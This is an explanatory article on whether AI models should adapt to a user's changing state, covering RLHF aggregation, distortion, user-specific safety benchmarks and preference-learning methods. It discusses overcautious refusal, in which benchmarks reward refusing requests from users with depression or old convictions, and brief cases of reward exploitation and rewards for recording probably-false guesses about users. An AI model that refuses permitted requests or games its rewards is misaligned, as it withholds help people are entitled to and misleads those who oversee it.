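# User-specific alignment: should an AI system adapt to one person's state, within a session and over a long relationship?

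## What does it mean to align a system with one user's state?

User-specific alignment means fitting an AI system's behaviour to the person using it. Alignment in general is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and in their interest, and developers mostly pursue it with one standard of good behaviour for all users. User-specific alignment can include adapting to a person's state, meaning conditions that change, such as how much mental effort a task is demanding of them, how sure they are of an answer, and whether they could still do the job without the system. A system that did this might answer the same question from the same person differently at different times. Whether it should is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing how an assistant acquires its standard behaviour.

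### How an assistant gets one policy

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text to predict which word comes next. Predicting text doesn't by itself make the model helpful, so developers train it further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual stages. People first write good answers to sample prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This is slow and costly, and it works badly for qualities such as tone or politeness, where no single answer is correct. Comparing two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one, so in the next stage people compare answers. In one example from a public dataset, two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred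 that answer.

Developers use a large number of such choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. The standard assumption is that only the gap between two scores matters:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the two answers have equal scores, the chance that a rater picks A is 50%. If A scores two points higher, the chance is about 88%, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. In the last stage, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour, because otherwise it may drift towards answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It produces a policy, which is a rule learned in training for choosing a response in a given situation.

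The human judgements used to train a model can come from few people. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for its InstructGPT models, an early landmark of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Developers still use the method, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes all its scores at this stage from a publicly available reward model and collects no new human ratings.

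Nothing in the score refers to the person asking. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes training as aiming at the average of the behaviour that each user would prefer in that context. If seven users in ten want a finished spreadsheet and three want a hint, a policy that cannot tell them apart leans towards the finished spreadsheet for all ten. Replies still vary, because the policy takes the conversation as its input, and someone who writes "explain it simply" gets a simpler explanation. But the policy applies the same rule to every user, and that rule is based on a single idea of a good answer.

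### Preferences, traits and states

A preference is what a user would choose or rate higher, such as short answers over long ones. A trait is a feature of the user that is stable over months, such as expertise in tax law or a liking for hard problems. A state, such as fatigue, changes within minutes or over weeks. Work on personalisation has mostly dealt with the lasting features. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, distinguish systems that adapt to a user's taste in style, to their values, or to stored knowledge about them, but have no separate category for states.

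A user's preferences can diverge from their state. An exhausted person prefers the short answer tonight but will want the long one on Saturday. Someone who has lost the ability to do a task may prefer every time that the system do it.

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to find out how much of what people show in writing is trait and how much is state. They took three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, always from different forums, and used a language model to rate every post on 26 psychological scales. Then they split the variation according to an equation from personality research:

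observed profile = trait + state + measurement error

About 26% of the variation was between people, and 74% was within the same person from post to post. The 74% includes measurement error, which the design cannot separate from state. The two methods of reading a post also correlated at only 0.06 on the same scale, though they agreed far better (0.71) on the overall shape of a profile. State therefore probably accounts for less than 74% of the variation, by an unknown amount. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) summarises older research that fits this general picture. In that research, most variation in trait-related behaviour occurs within a person, and one theory defines a trait as the distribution of someone's states around a stable level.

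Harry and colleagues imagine a student, John, who writes for help twice, once in panic after hours without progress and once eager to talk through two promising ideas. A skilled professor would start with reassurance in the first case and go straight to the ideas in the second. Three language models gave nearly the same replies whatever psychological profile came with the question. Reward models' scores did vary with the profile, but in contradictory directions, and the user one model favoured most was the one another penalised most. A developer who trained on such scores would unintentionally determine how vulnerable users are treated.

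### Load, confidence and dependence

A hypothetical accountant knows bookkeeping well but has never built a financial model, a linked spreadsheet that projects a company's income, balance sheet and cash into future years. She learns to build them with an AI assistant over eight months.

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its presentation place on a person's limited working memory, and it changes within minutes. After a long day of closing the month's books, the accountant asks how interest on a loan feeds through the three financial statements. She gets a thorough reply with six new terms and has forgotten the beginning by the time she reaches the end. The same reply would have suited her on a free Saturday. Load also depends on what she already knows. *KnowSim* (2026), which tests assistants on simulated users who learn, gives an idea a weight of 1.75 if the user has never met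 it and 0.35 once they know it well, so a reply that mentions four ideas puts a load of 7.0 on a newcomer and 1.4 on someone who knows all four well. These numbers are simulator settings and don't apply to people, but the pattern does. Load can fall during a conversation because the user has learned something, even if the replies stay as long as before.

Her confidence, whether in her own work or in the system's answers, changes over the course of a task. Both kinds should be judged by calibration, the match between how confident she is in an answer and how often such answers are right. In week 14 her balance sheet balances at the first attempt, and she takes this as proof that her valuation of the company is sound. But a balance check can't test the valuation's assumption that the company will grow by 6% a year forever, which would eventually make it larger than the economy around it.

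Dependence is a lasting condition that builds over months, in which a user feels unable to cope or work without the system, or suffers when it is absent. Reliance is the use of the system's output or support, and much of it is harmless, as when the accountant looks up the syntax of a formula. Overreliance means relying on wrong output, or relying in a way that harms the user. It can leave traces in a conversation, and *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) lists copy-pasting, a weak grasp of the task and accepting information despite hesitation. By month eight the accountant pastes in each request from her manager and forwards what comes back. When the manager asks in a meeting why cash falls in the third year, she cannot work it out, a problem no single session would have revealed.

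### The adaptation loop

Any system that adapts to a user's state repeatedly observes signals, estimates the state from them, chooses a response based on the estimate, and observes what the user does next.

Health researchers were designing such cycles independently of chatbots, under the name just-in-time adaptive interventions. *Ecological momentary interventions for mental health* quotes a definition of these as aiming to give "the right type/amount of support, at the right time". *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes an example for people who want to stop smoking. Every two waking hours, the programme can use the person's reported stress to choose between an easy self-regulation exercise, a more demanding one, and leaving them alone. The designers separately measure whether the person used self-regulation strategies in the past hour and whether they had gone seven days without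 smoking by week 12. An assistant also needs separate short-term and long-term measures. A reply that clears up the accountant's confusion within a minute succeeds on the short-term measure but may not improve her ability to build a model by herself in the autumn.

A chatbot has to infer a user's state mainly from text and timing. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026) proposes estimating cognitive load from the length of the user's messages, phrases such as "let me rephrase", and the time between turns. When the estimate is high, the assistant explains unfamiliar concepts in advance and puts less into each reply. These signals are ambiguous. A long pause from the accountant may mean that she is lost, or that she is checking a formula against last year's accounts.

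Over months, a system also faces the difficulty of revising old conclusions about the user. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) treats the user's state as hidden and each message as partial, noisy evidence of it. In one example, a user who once mentioned cycling to work every day reports a broken leg. The new message doesn't contradict the old one, but a request for a commuting plan now needs a different answer. Across a range of systems tested on 400 such cases, the best model reached 55.2% accuracy, and systems often retrieved the newer information but failed to act on it. These cases concern facts that users at least mention, like their health or address, but few people announce that they can no longer do their job alone.

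A system that adapts to a user's state also changes that state. An accountant who receives finished financial models gets less practice building them, and then sends requests that seem to call for a finished model.

### Four degrees of adaptation

Systems can run this loop fully, in part or not at all.

| Degree | What the system draws on | What the accountant gets on a tired evening |
|---|---|---|
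| No adaptation | The current request | The walk-through that anyone would get for that question |
| Explicit settings | Instructions she has given, such as "keep answers short" | A short answer, as on every other evening |
| Learned preference profile | Her past choices and stored notes about her | A worked example from retail, because she has liked those before |
| Continuous state tracking | Signals from this session and from earlier months | One step at a time tonight, a fuller answer on Saturday |

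Explicit settings are the easiest to defend, because the user knows what she asked for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, lets users adjust the defaults within bounds that the deploying business allows. But a setting helps only a user who knows her own state and remembers to change the setting when that state changes, and both are hard for an overconfident user.

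A learned profile removes that burden and tends to record lasting facts about the user. Among the notes with psychological content that ChatGPT had stored about its users, *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found desires or intentions in nearly 90% and emotions or perceptions in about 20%, with some notes in both groups. The accountant's profile would thus be more likely to contain her wish to learn financial modelling than her exhaustion on a particular Tuesday. Guan and colleagues point out that most methods also treat a user's stated preferences as constant across contexts.

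A system that tracks a user's state continuously needs some way to pass its estimate to the model. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested a short note, placed ahead of the model's instructions, that gave percentages for the user's readiness, flow and stability and told the model to adapt. The researchers' company developed the signal under test. The researchers invented the states, so the study tested the use of an estimate, not its accuracy. Raters tended to prefer replies written with the note, although the margin clearly exceeded chance in only three of eight comparisons. They showed no reliable preference for replies written with the right state over replies written with a wrong one. The note may have helped only as a general reminder to be considerate, but the samples were too small to tell.

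### Week 1 and week 30

In week 1 the accountant asks for a loan schedule (a table of balances, interest and repayments). The best response is probably a complete worked example with every step explained. In week 30 she asks for another schedule in almost the same words.

Research on teaching gives one reason to adapt answers to what a user already knows. Guidance that helps beginners stops helping people who know more, and can hinder them, a pattern called the expertise reversal effect. In studies that *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* reviews, readers with little background understood a fuller text more deeply, while readers with enough background did better with a leaner one. *Rethinking pre-training* gives the usual explanation: experts already hold the material as organised knowledge, so detailed instruction is redundant and adds to their mental load.

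That doesn't settle the matter, because thirty weeks have not made the accountant an expert. Two different kinds of user could send her message. One has learned to build the schedule and wants to save twenty minutes. The other has received thirty schedules without building any, and she no longer learns from the explained example because she has stopped reading the explanation. She might gain more from attempting the first three rows herself. Both would probably rate the finished schedule highest, so a profile of their preferences could not distinguish them.

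An assistant can estimate the accountant's skill correctly and still not know what she wants from it. Askell and colleagues accept the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". They note that someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but that the case changes if the person has said they want to improve. The accountant said this in week 1, but by week 30 she may have a deadline tomorrow, or a new role in which other people build the models. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that the fixed goal and static user profile assumed in much work on single sessions do not hold over months of use.

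### Care or surveillance

People who want systems to track a user's state regard ignoring it as a failure of care. A tutor who answered John in the same words whether he was panicking or confident would seem obtuse rather than neutral. Askell and colleagues want Claude to weigh a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. For example, when someone says they will lose their job unless the code works, they want Claude to consider whether to address that person's stress. On this view, a uniform policy treats exhausted and dependent users as if they were neither.

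Opponents see the same loop as surveillance. To slow down for a tired accountant, the system has to estimate that she is tired, and to respond to dependence it has to keep months of records about her. A salesman could use the same estimates to see when her judgement is weakest. Kirk and colleagues list profiling and over-reliance among the risks of personalised systems, alongside gains in usefulness and in the user's control. Some design choices add to the concern. A fuller version of the note in PresenceBench instructed the model to adapt silently and to disclose the scores only if the user asked, though it also forbade using the state to override the user's choices. The designers may have meant this as tact, but the accountant might not see it that way if she found out that the system had been giving her shorter answers without telling her why.

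Part of this disagreement depends on evidence about how accurate the estimates are for one person, and whether acting on an accurate estimate is better than ordinary considerateness. Another part would remain even if measurement were perfect, because the system may change the wishes it is supposed to serve. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) places this problem at the centre of alignment. Suppose the system knew the accountant's state exactly, and in week 30 she asked for the finished schedule, fully aware that she was forgetting how to make one. A devoted teacher might withhold it, but the accountant could reasonably object that she did not hire the system to teach her.

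## What is lost, and what is gained, when every user gets the same policy?

A developer who trains one policy for everyone has to settle disagreements between users. Guan and colleagues describe the result as an average of what users want, which is only roughly right. A true average would account for how much each answer matters to each person, but a rater who picks one of two answers shows only which one they prefer, not how strongly. Training combines these choices much like an election combines votes, and it can favor an answer even when most users would prefer a particular alternative.

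### The voting rule in preference training

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model. The rater's identity is hidden context, because developers pool the choices anonymously. So are the instructions that a rater was following, and even the day of the week if it affects what people like. The three researchers proved that standard training on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, named after an 18th-century voting rule. An answer's Borda count is how often it beats a random alternative:

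Borda(a) = average over alternatives b of P(a random rater prefers a to b)

The reason lies in how training fits the scores. If an answer wins more often than the gaps between its score and the others predict, training raises its score, and if it wins less often, training lowers it. The scores settle when, for every answer a,

sum over b of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))) = sum over b of P(a beats b)

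The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a, and the right side is the number a actually gets. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short version of the last step. If an answer's comparison with itself counts as half a win, the left side is the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with more total wins must have a higher score. The predicted and actual totals have to match, but the predictions for particular pairs can be wrong.

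The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, randomly drawn pairs and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models score millions of answers with one set of parameters, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model scores one answer above another even though every rater ranked it lower.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks an assistant for help with a report, and the assistant can respond with a finished draft, hints, or a summary of the topic. The values in this example are invented.

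| | Finished draft | Hints | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of users | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of users | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Mean value | 6.4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Borda score (wins against the other two, added up) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Each option's score is the sum of the shares of users who prefer it to each of the other two. The draft scores 1.2, because 60% of users prefer it to the hints and the same 60% prefer it to the summary. The hints score 1.4, because 40% prefer them to the draft and everyone prefers them to the summary. The summary scores 0.4, because 40% prefer it to the draft and nobody prefers it to the hints. Training therefore picks the hints, with a mean value of 2.4, although the draft would give 6.4 and a majority prefers it to either alternative. An assistant that gave each group its favourite would reach 7.2.

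Solving the equation above for this case gives scores of about 1.55 for the hints, 1.24 for the draft and 0 for the summary. The fitted model predicts that the hints beat the draft 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%, and that they beat the summary 82% of the time, when they always do. These errors cancel, so the predicted win rates for the hints add up to 1.4, as the true rates do and as the equation requires.

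Of the 4.8 points lost here, 4.0 come from choosing the wrong single answer and only 0.8 from giving everyone the same one. A better way of combining users' choices would recover most of the loss without any personalisation. But this split depends on how much users value each kind of answer. If the 40% valued hints at 13 instead of 3, the best single answer would still give 6.4 points, while fitting the answer to each group would give 11.2.

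The summary is nobody's favourite, but it affects which answer wins because the hints gain much of their score by beating it. If the summary came up in comparisons less than half as often as each of the other answers, the draft would win. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give a similar case, in which raising one answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the rule also gives raters a reason to misreport what they like. If the 60% pretended to prefer the summary to the hints, the hints' score would fall to 0.8 and the draft would win.

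Some developers implicitly use a different rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems first label each pair of answers by majority vote, discarding the size of the majority. Training then ranks answers by how many of these votes they win, and the draft wins both of its votes.

The 60% and the 40% could also be one person's days. Suppose the accountant from the previous section has a deadline on 60% of her days and time to learn on the other 40%, and values the three answers accordingly. The table still holds, but its means are now averages over her days. A fixed profile that has correctly learned her best single answer gives her a draft every day, which averages 6.4 and is the wrong answer on 40% of days. A system that followed her state would average 7.2 if it always read her correctly. If it misread more than one day in seven, at the same rate on both kinds of day, she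 would be better off with a draft every day.

### Why comparisons can't show how much an answer matters

Training is sometimes right to pick the hints. Suppose the 60% value the draft at only 3 and the 40% value the hints at 10, with everything else unchanged. Every user makes the same choices as before, so the reward model comes out the same, but the hints now have the higher mean value, 5.2 against 2.2. No training method can distinguish these two populations using only their choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the highest mean value.

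Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants. Most of its customers come from well-off families and prefer to read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training on their choices makes the assistant mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but some poorer students lose information that would have shown them how to afford college. A method that took into account how strongly users held their preferences would keep the assistant mentioning the grant. But the researchers warn that it could also hand control to the users with the most extreme preferences.

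More generally, Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as rewarding breadth of acceptance over depth of support, which favours bland answers over distinctive ones. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, there are three equally large groups of users. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but training favours the medium ones.

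### Distortion

How bad can this get? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a ratio they call distortion:

distortion = highest average value that any single policy could reach / average value that the trained policy reaches

A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations of users, given unlimited data. For the population in the worked example, the ratio is 6.4 / 2.4, or about 2.7. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best single policy.

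The bounds depend on β, which describes how reliably people pick the answer they value more. If values run from 0 to 1 and β = 5, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of cases, and an answer worth 0.75 over one worth 0.25 in 92%. More reliable choices make distortion worse, because wavering between two answers shows that they are close in value, and a user who always picks the better one reveals nothing about the size of the difference.

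| Method | No limit on departing from the starting model | Kept close to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF and direct preference optimisation | At least about β, at most of order β² | Grows at least exponentially with β, and in some set-ups has no limit |

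Direct preference optimisation is a common variant of RLHF that trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers would not, on average, lose a vote against those of any rival policy. In the worked example, it would choose the draft. The approximations hold for large β. At β = 5, the exact lower bound is 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average value.

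The exponential figure looked like a serious problem for RLHF, because developers do keep the assistant close to its starting model. A later paper that shares an author with the first, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, makes the figure less alarming. It studies RLHF with capped rewards and traces the exponential distortion to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model tends to write. When the two match, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. The paper's plain-language summary concludes that differences between users don't usually make RLHF break down by themselves.

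These are worst cases over every possible population, so they set limits and don't estimate how much real users lose. Distortion also compares a trained policy only with the best single policy, so a developer could reduce it to 1 and still give the 40% a draft they didn't want.

### What one policy can and can't achieve

Shirali and colleagues conclude that when users fall into types with different tastes, a single policy should aim for the highest average reward across types. Making the worst-off type as happy as possible would be more protective, but the data can't show which type that is. Choices reveal the gaps between a person's scores but not their overall level. Only an average, possibly a weighted one, gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the data.

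That average can't be learned from anonymous choices, but a little more information helps. Shirali and colleagues' method can correct part of the error if developers know which two comparisons came from the same rater. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which types exist and how common they are. They also report that the time a rater takes to decide carries information about how strongly the rater feels. None of this requires knowing anything about the person who later uses the assistant.

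Even if developers had every type's verdict on every pair of answers, methods that skip the reward model could not use all of this data and still reach the right policy. Shirali and colleagues found a training objective for these methods that would reach it, but the objective uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They also proved that no other correct objective could use the remaining pairs. To use them, developers would have to train and store a reward model for each type.

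Beyond this point, no method of combining preferences can make a single policy serve users better on average. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give the simplest case in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Half of the users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other half the reverse. Any policy that treats all users the same, including one that chooses at random, averages 1/2. A policy with access to which half each user belongs to can give everyone their preferred answer and average 1.

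Their own method trains one policy that takes a user's group memberships as an input, and it gives each group a guarantee relative to the best fixed policy for that group. Groups may overlap, so a user can count as both a beginner and a tax specialist. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. In the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning without group information. This means the group received about 93% of the value of its own best fixed policy, instead of 78%.

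The method requires data on each user's group membership during both training and use, and developers have to name the groups beforehand. It helps most when the members of a group want nearly the same thing. If users' visible traits are unrelated to their tastes, the method doesn't improve the worst case. For the same precision, a guarantee for a group that makes up 1% of users requires about a hundred times as many comparisons in total as one for the whole population. "Accountants with a deadline tomorrow" would count as a group, but its membership changes daily, and the system has to guess it.

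### When the same answer is safe for one user and not for another

The losses so far have been in usefulness, but with health or money, the wrong answer can also harm someone. *SafeCRS* (2026), a study of chatbots that recommend things such as films, objects that standard methods define safety for the population as a whole and block the same content for everyone, although a horror film may be fine for most viewers and harmful to someone with a history of trauma. *CASTLE* (2026), a safety benchmark for students, finds that most evaluations also treat safety as the same for everyone.

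*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces U-SafeBench, which tests whether models take account of what they know about a user. It contains 157 user profiles, each describing a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,936 pairs of a profile and an instruction. In 1,507 pairs, the instruction would be harmless from most people but is risky from this user, such as an order for beer from a pregnant user. The other 429 pair an instruction of the same kind with a healthy adult who has no criminal record. The model receives the profile along with the instruction. Its safety score is the share of risky instructions it refuses, and its helpfulness score is the share of harmless ones it carries out.

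Eighteen models averaged 18.6% on safety and 81.6% on helpfulness. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8% of the risky requests, and GPT-4o refused 31.9%. Models did better on requests that might assist a crime (42.7%) than on those that threatened the user's mental health (16.7%) or physical health (10.3%). They did worst as agents acting for the user, for example by making a purchase. Models that refused more risky requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

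In and colleagues then had each model write down what it should avoid with the particular user before answering. Among the fifteen general-purpose models, mean safety rose from 21.3% to 28.0% and helpfulness fell from 79.8% to 77.9%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose to 83.5%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's assistants, but the gain from a change in prompting suggests that some of the models had the relevant knowledge and failed to apply it.

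U-SafeBench's scoring treats refusal as the only safe response, so an assistant that answered a question carefully and mentioned the danger would fail. It also measures helpfulness only with healthy users who have clean records, so an assistant that refused every request from anyone with depression would lose no points on either score. Although the benchmark can show that models overlook a user's circumstances, it doesn't measure how well they treat people in those circumstances.

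Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Safe for Whom?* by grading the advice itself. They used Reddit posts to write general questions about health and personal finance, then collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Professionals in the two fields invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once given the client's profile.

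When the scoring model saw no client profile, the answers scored about 5, which the scale labels safe. When it saw the profile, the same answers scored 5 to 6 for clients of low vulnerability, so the generic score was fair or slightly strict for them. For highly vulnerable clients, the score fell to 3, or somewhat unsafe. This drop appeared with all three assistants and in both fields. No human experts checked the scoring model, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its exact size.

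Vulnerable users get better answers when they mention their situation, but a few facts in an opening message aren't enough. Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts about the client to each question, starting either with those that professionals considered most relevant to safety or with those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to disclose. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score for a generic user. Which list they used made no significant difference because the two were nearly the same, so people seem to know what matters. The study didn't test longer conversations, where the assistant could ask for the rest.

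Assistants that lack important information about a user may not ask for it. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that accept both images and text on 5,181 scenarios in which a hidden fact about the user made ordinary advice risky. For example, a suggestion about food in a photo could endanger someone with a nut allergy. The models answered directly in 86% to 99% of cases, and models that reason at length before replying were no better at noticing that information was missing. Without the user's profile, no model averaged above 2.6 out of 5 for safety in any of the twelve fields tested, but all of them improved substantially when they had it.

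Knowing more about the user can also make a system less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that a harmless personal history can make models more likely to grant harmful requests.

### The case for treating everyone alike

Nothing above shows that a developer should fit the policy to each user. Shirali and colleagues themselves say that a single policy may be preferable where a widely shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. An assistant should not tell a user that a false claim is true, even if the user would like to hear it, and a fixed standard leaves less room for flattery.

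Equal treatment is a separate reason for a uniform policy, under which nobody gets less information because of what the system believes about them. U-SafeBench includes a question about how to start a fire quickly, which is ordinary camping advice, but the model is expected to refuse if the user has a conviction for arson. Someone who served a sentence years ago and now wants to go camping might fairly resent that. So might a person with depression who finds that the assistant has become guarded about subjects it discusses freely with others. A rule made for their protection would put these people at a disadvantage, and they may never learn that other users get a fuller answer.

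The usual objection to giving everyone the same advice is that it isn't equal treatment if the advice is safe for a salaried professional and dangerous for someone in debt. Kempermann and colleagues' results support this. But the objection is a better argument for tailoring advice to a user's circumstances than for withholding information because of them. Telling a person in debt about an extra risk gives them more information than others get, while refusing to answer gives them less. The case for uniformity is therefore much harder to answer when the assistant adapts by refusing.

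Even the Borda rule looks better if we care most about the worst-served users. In the worked example, the hints are worth at least 2 to everybody, whereas the draft is worth only 1 to the 40%, so the hints are the better choice by that standard. A broadly acceptable answer may be dull, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of people with one product has some reason to prefer an answer that few of them strongly dislike.

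Predictability matters because people learn to use a tool partly by comparing results. If the accountant and a colleague ask the same question under a uniform policy and get different advice, the cause is chance or a difference in wording. Under an adaptive policy, the cause could also be something the system has inferred about one of them, which neither can check. Her firm would also find it harder to write guidance for staff. Under a uniform policy, the developer can reproduce a mistake that a user reports without reconstructing that user's history.

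The strongest argument for a uniform policy is probably that it is easier to test. Before release, a developer can put a fixed set of questions to it and learn something about how it will treat everyone who asks them. A policy that adapts to the user has to be tested with different kinds of users as well. Kempermann and colleagues used 48 questions and nine client profiles per theme, or 432 combinations for each assistant. Their profiles had 14 factors. If each factor had only two possible values, there would be 16,384 profiles and nearly 800,000 combinations with the same 48 questions, even without counting changes in a user's state during a conversation. Kempermann and colleagues concede that testing so many combinations may be intractable, and suggest concentrating on highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations. That is a sensible way to look for serious failures, but it can't establish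 how the system behaves with everyone else.

However, a test of a uniform policy is only as good as its assumptions about users. A developer would take a result like the generic score of 5 in *Safe for Whom?* as permission to release, but that score was two points too high for the people most at risk. Developers therefore need to test with varied user profiles, even if the assistant never sees them. They can invent these profiles, as the professionals in that study did, without collecting data from real users.

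A deployed adaptive system has no such option. The facts that changed the safety scores were things like income, debt and illness. U-SafeBench assumes that the system already knows a user's medical or criminal history, though In and colleagues suggest that a system could infer such facts from earlier chats when users don't volunteer them. A company that did this would build up a record of its users' diagnoses and convictions, which a uniform policy can work without. The users who needed the protection most would have the most sensitive records.

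A single policy may still provide some of the benefit of adapting to each user. An assistant could follow the same rule with everyone and still give different answers, if the rule is to ask before giving advice that would be dangerous to some people. Sun and colleagues built a small monitor that reads the image and the question and flags cases in which the assistant should hold back and ask for more context. Given one case that called for this and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly about 98% of the time. A developer can test such a rule before release, and users can see what the assistant is asking for and decline to answer. The drawback is an extra question for the many people who were never at risk. The rule also works only for facts that users know about themselves and are willing to share, so it handles a nut allergy better than the accountant's fading ability to build a model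 on her own.

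## How does a system learn one user's preferences and keep them current?

An assistant can ask a user about allergies once, but few people would tolerate questions about length, tone and layout before every reply. A personalised system therefore has to learn most preferences from what users say and how they react, and keep them between sessions. It may store them as written notes or as numbers, and some researchers train the model to work out whom it is talking to.

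### Notes and retrieval

The simplest method is to keep notes about the user. A language model reads past conversations and writes short statements, such as "prefers worked examples", which the system places in the prompt ahead of the next request. The model needs no extra training, and users can correct the notes if the product displays them.

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested each step of this method with human judges. The judges found fault with an additional 22% of the notes when the conversations came from real people instead of simulated ones. The most common problem was overgeneralisation, as when a model concluded from one translation request that the user "is learning French". Models also used too many of the notes. People considered about 20% of a user's notes relevant to a new request, while models chose 40% to 60%. Even when models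 received only relevant notes, the judges rated 54.6% of the personalised replies no better than generic ones. The judges were assessing on behalf of strangers, so the users themselves might have disagreed.

When the notes no longer fit in the prompt, the system has to retrieve the relevant ones. It converts stored passages and the new request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then fetches the passages closest to the request. This works better for facts than for preferences. A request for a loan schedule doesn't resemble the accountant's remark in week 1 that she wanted to learn to build models herself, so the search may miss it.

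### Numbers for each user

A system can also store a preference as a number. Guan and colleagues describe a reward model in which every reply gets a rating on several qualities, and each user has a stance on each quality from −1 (dislikes it) to 1 (likes it):

reward for this user = sum over qualities of (user's stance × reply's rating)

Suppose the accountant's stance is 0.8 on detail and −0.5 on informality. A very detailed, chatty reply with ratings of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.32. A less detailed, more formal reply with ratings of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 0.43, so it ranks higher. Another user's stances could reverse the order without any change to the ratings.

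A system can learn such numbers from a user's choices without being given a list of named qualities. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave each user a vector, a list of numbers that acts like ten invented words at the start of the prompt. Each vector is a mixture of components that all users share, so the system can learn most of what it needs from everyone and only the proportions from the individual.

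In 2023, the researchers collected ratings from 1,500 people. Two years later, 530 of them returned and compared four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the version with personal vectors 5.8 points above the original model. A version trained on everyone's pooled choices scored 4.3 points above the original, so most of the gain came from better training for everyone, as in the previous section's worked example. Fitting the model to the individual added only about 1.5 points. The version with notes in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the original, largely because it wrote shorter replies.

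### Training a model to infer a profile

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, trained an assistant to build a profile during the conversation. Their method, RLPA (Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Alignment), requires someone who knows the correct profile, so they used a simulated user. GPT-4o-mini received a hidden profile of traits, tastes and goals, with instructions to reveal it gradually. At every turn, the assistant wrote a reply and its current estimate of the profile as a list of labelled slots. It then received two rewards, which training added together. One measured the accuracy of the profile:

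profile reward = 2 × correct slots / (slots filled in + slots in the true profile)

If the true profile has ten slots and the assistant has filled in six, four of them correctly, the reward is 8/16, or 0.5. Omissions and errors both lower the reward, but an extra guess with more than a 25% chance of being right, half the current reward, still raises its expected value. The assistant can therefore gain by recording things about the user that are probably false.

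The response reward measured whether the reply fitted the estimated profile. GPT-4o-mini gave this score too, and also checked that the reply was natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative. A failure on any of the five reduced the reward to zero. Training maximised the expected total over the conversation:

sum over turns t of γ^(t−1) × (profile reward + response reward)

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later turns count. Because they count, the assistant benefits from learning something early that will improve its later replies.

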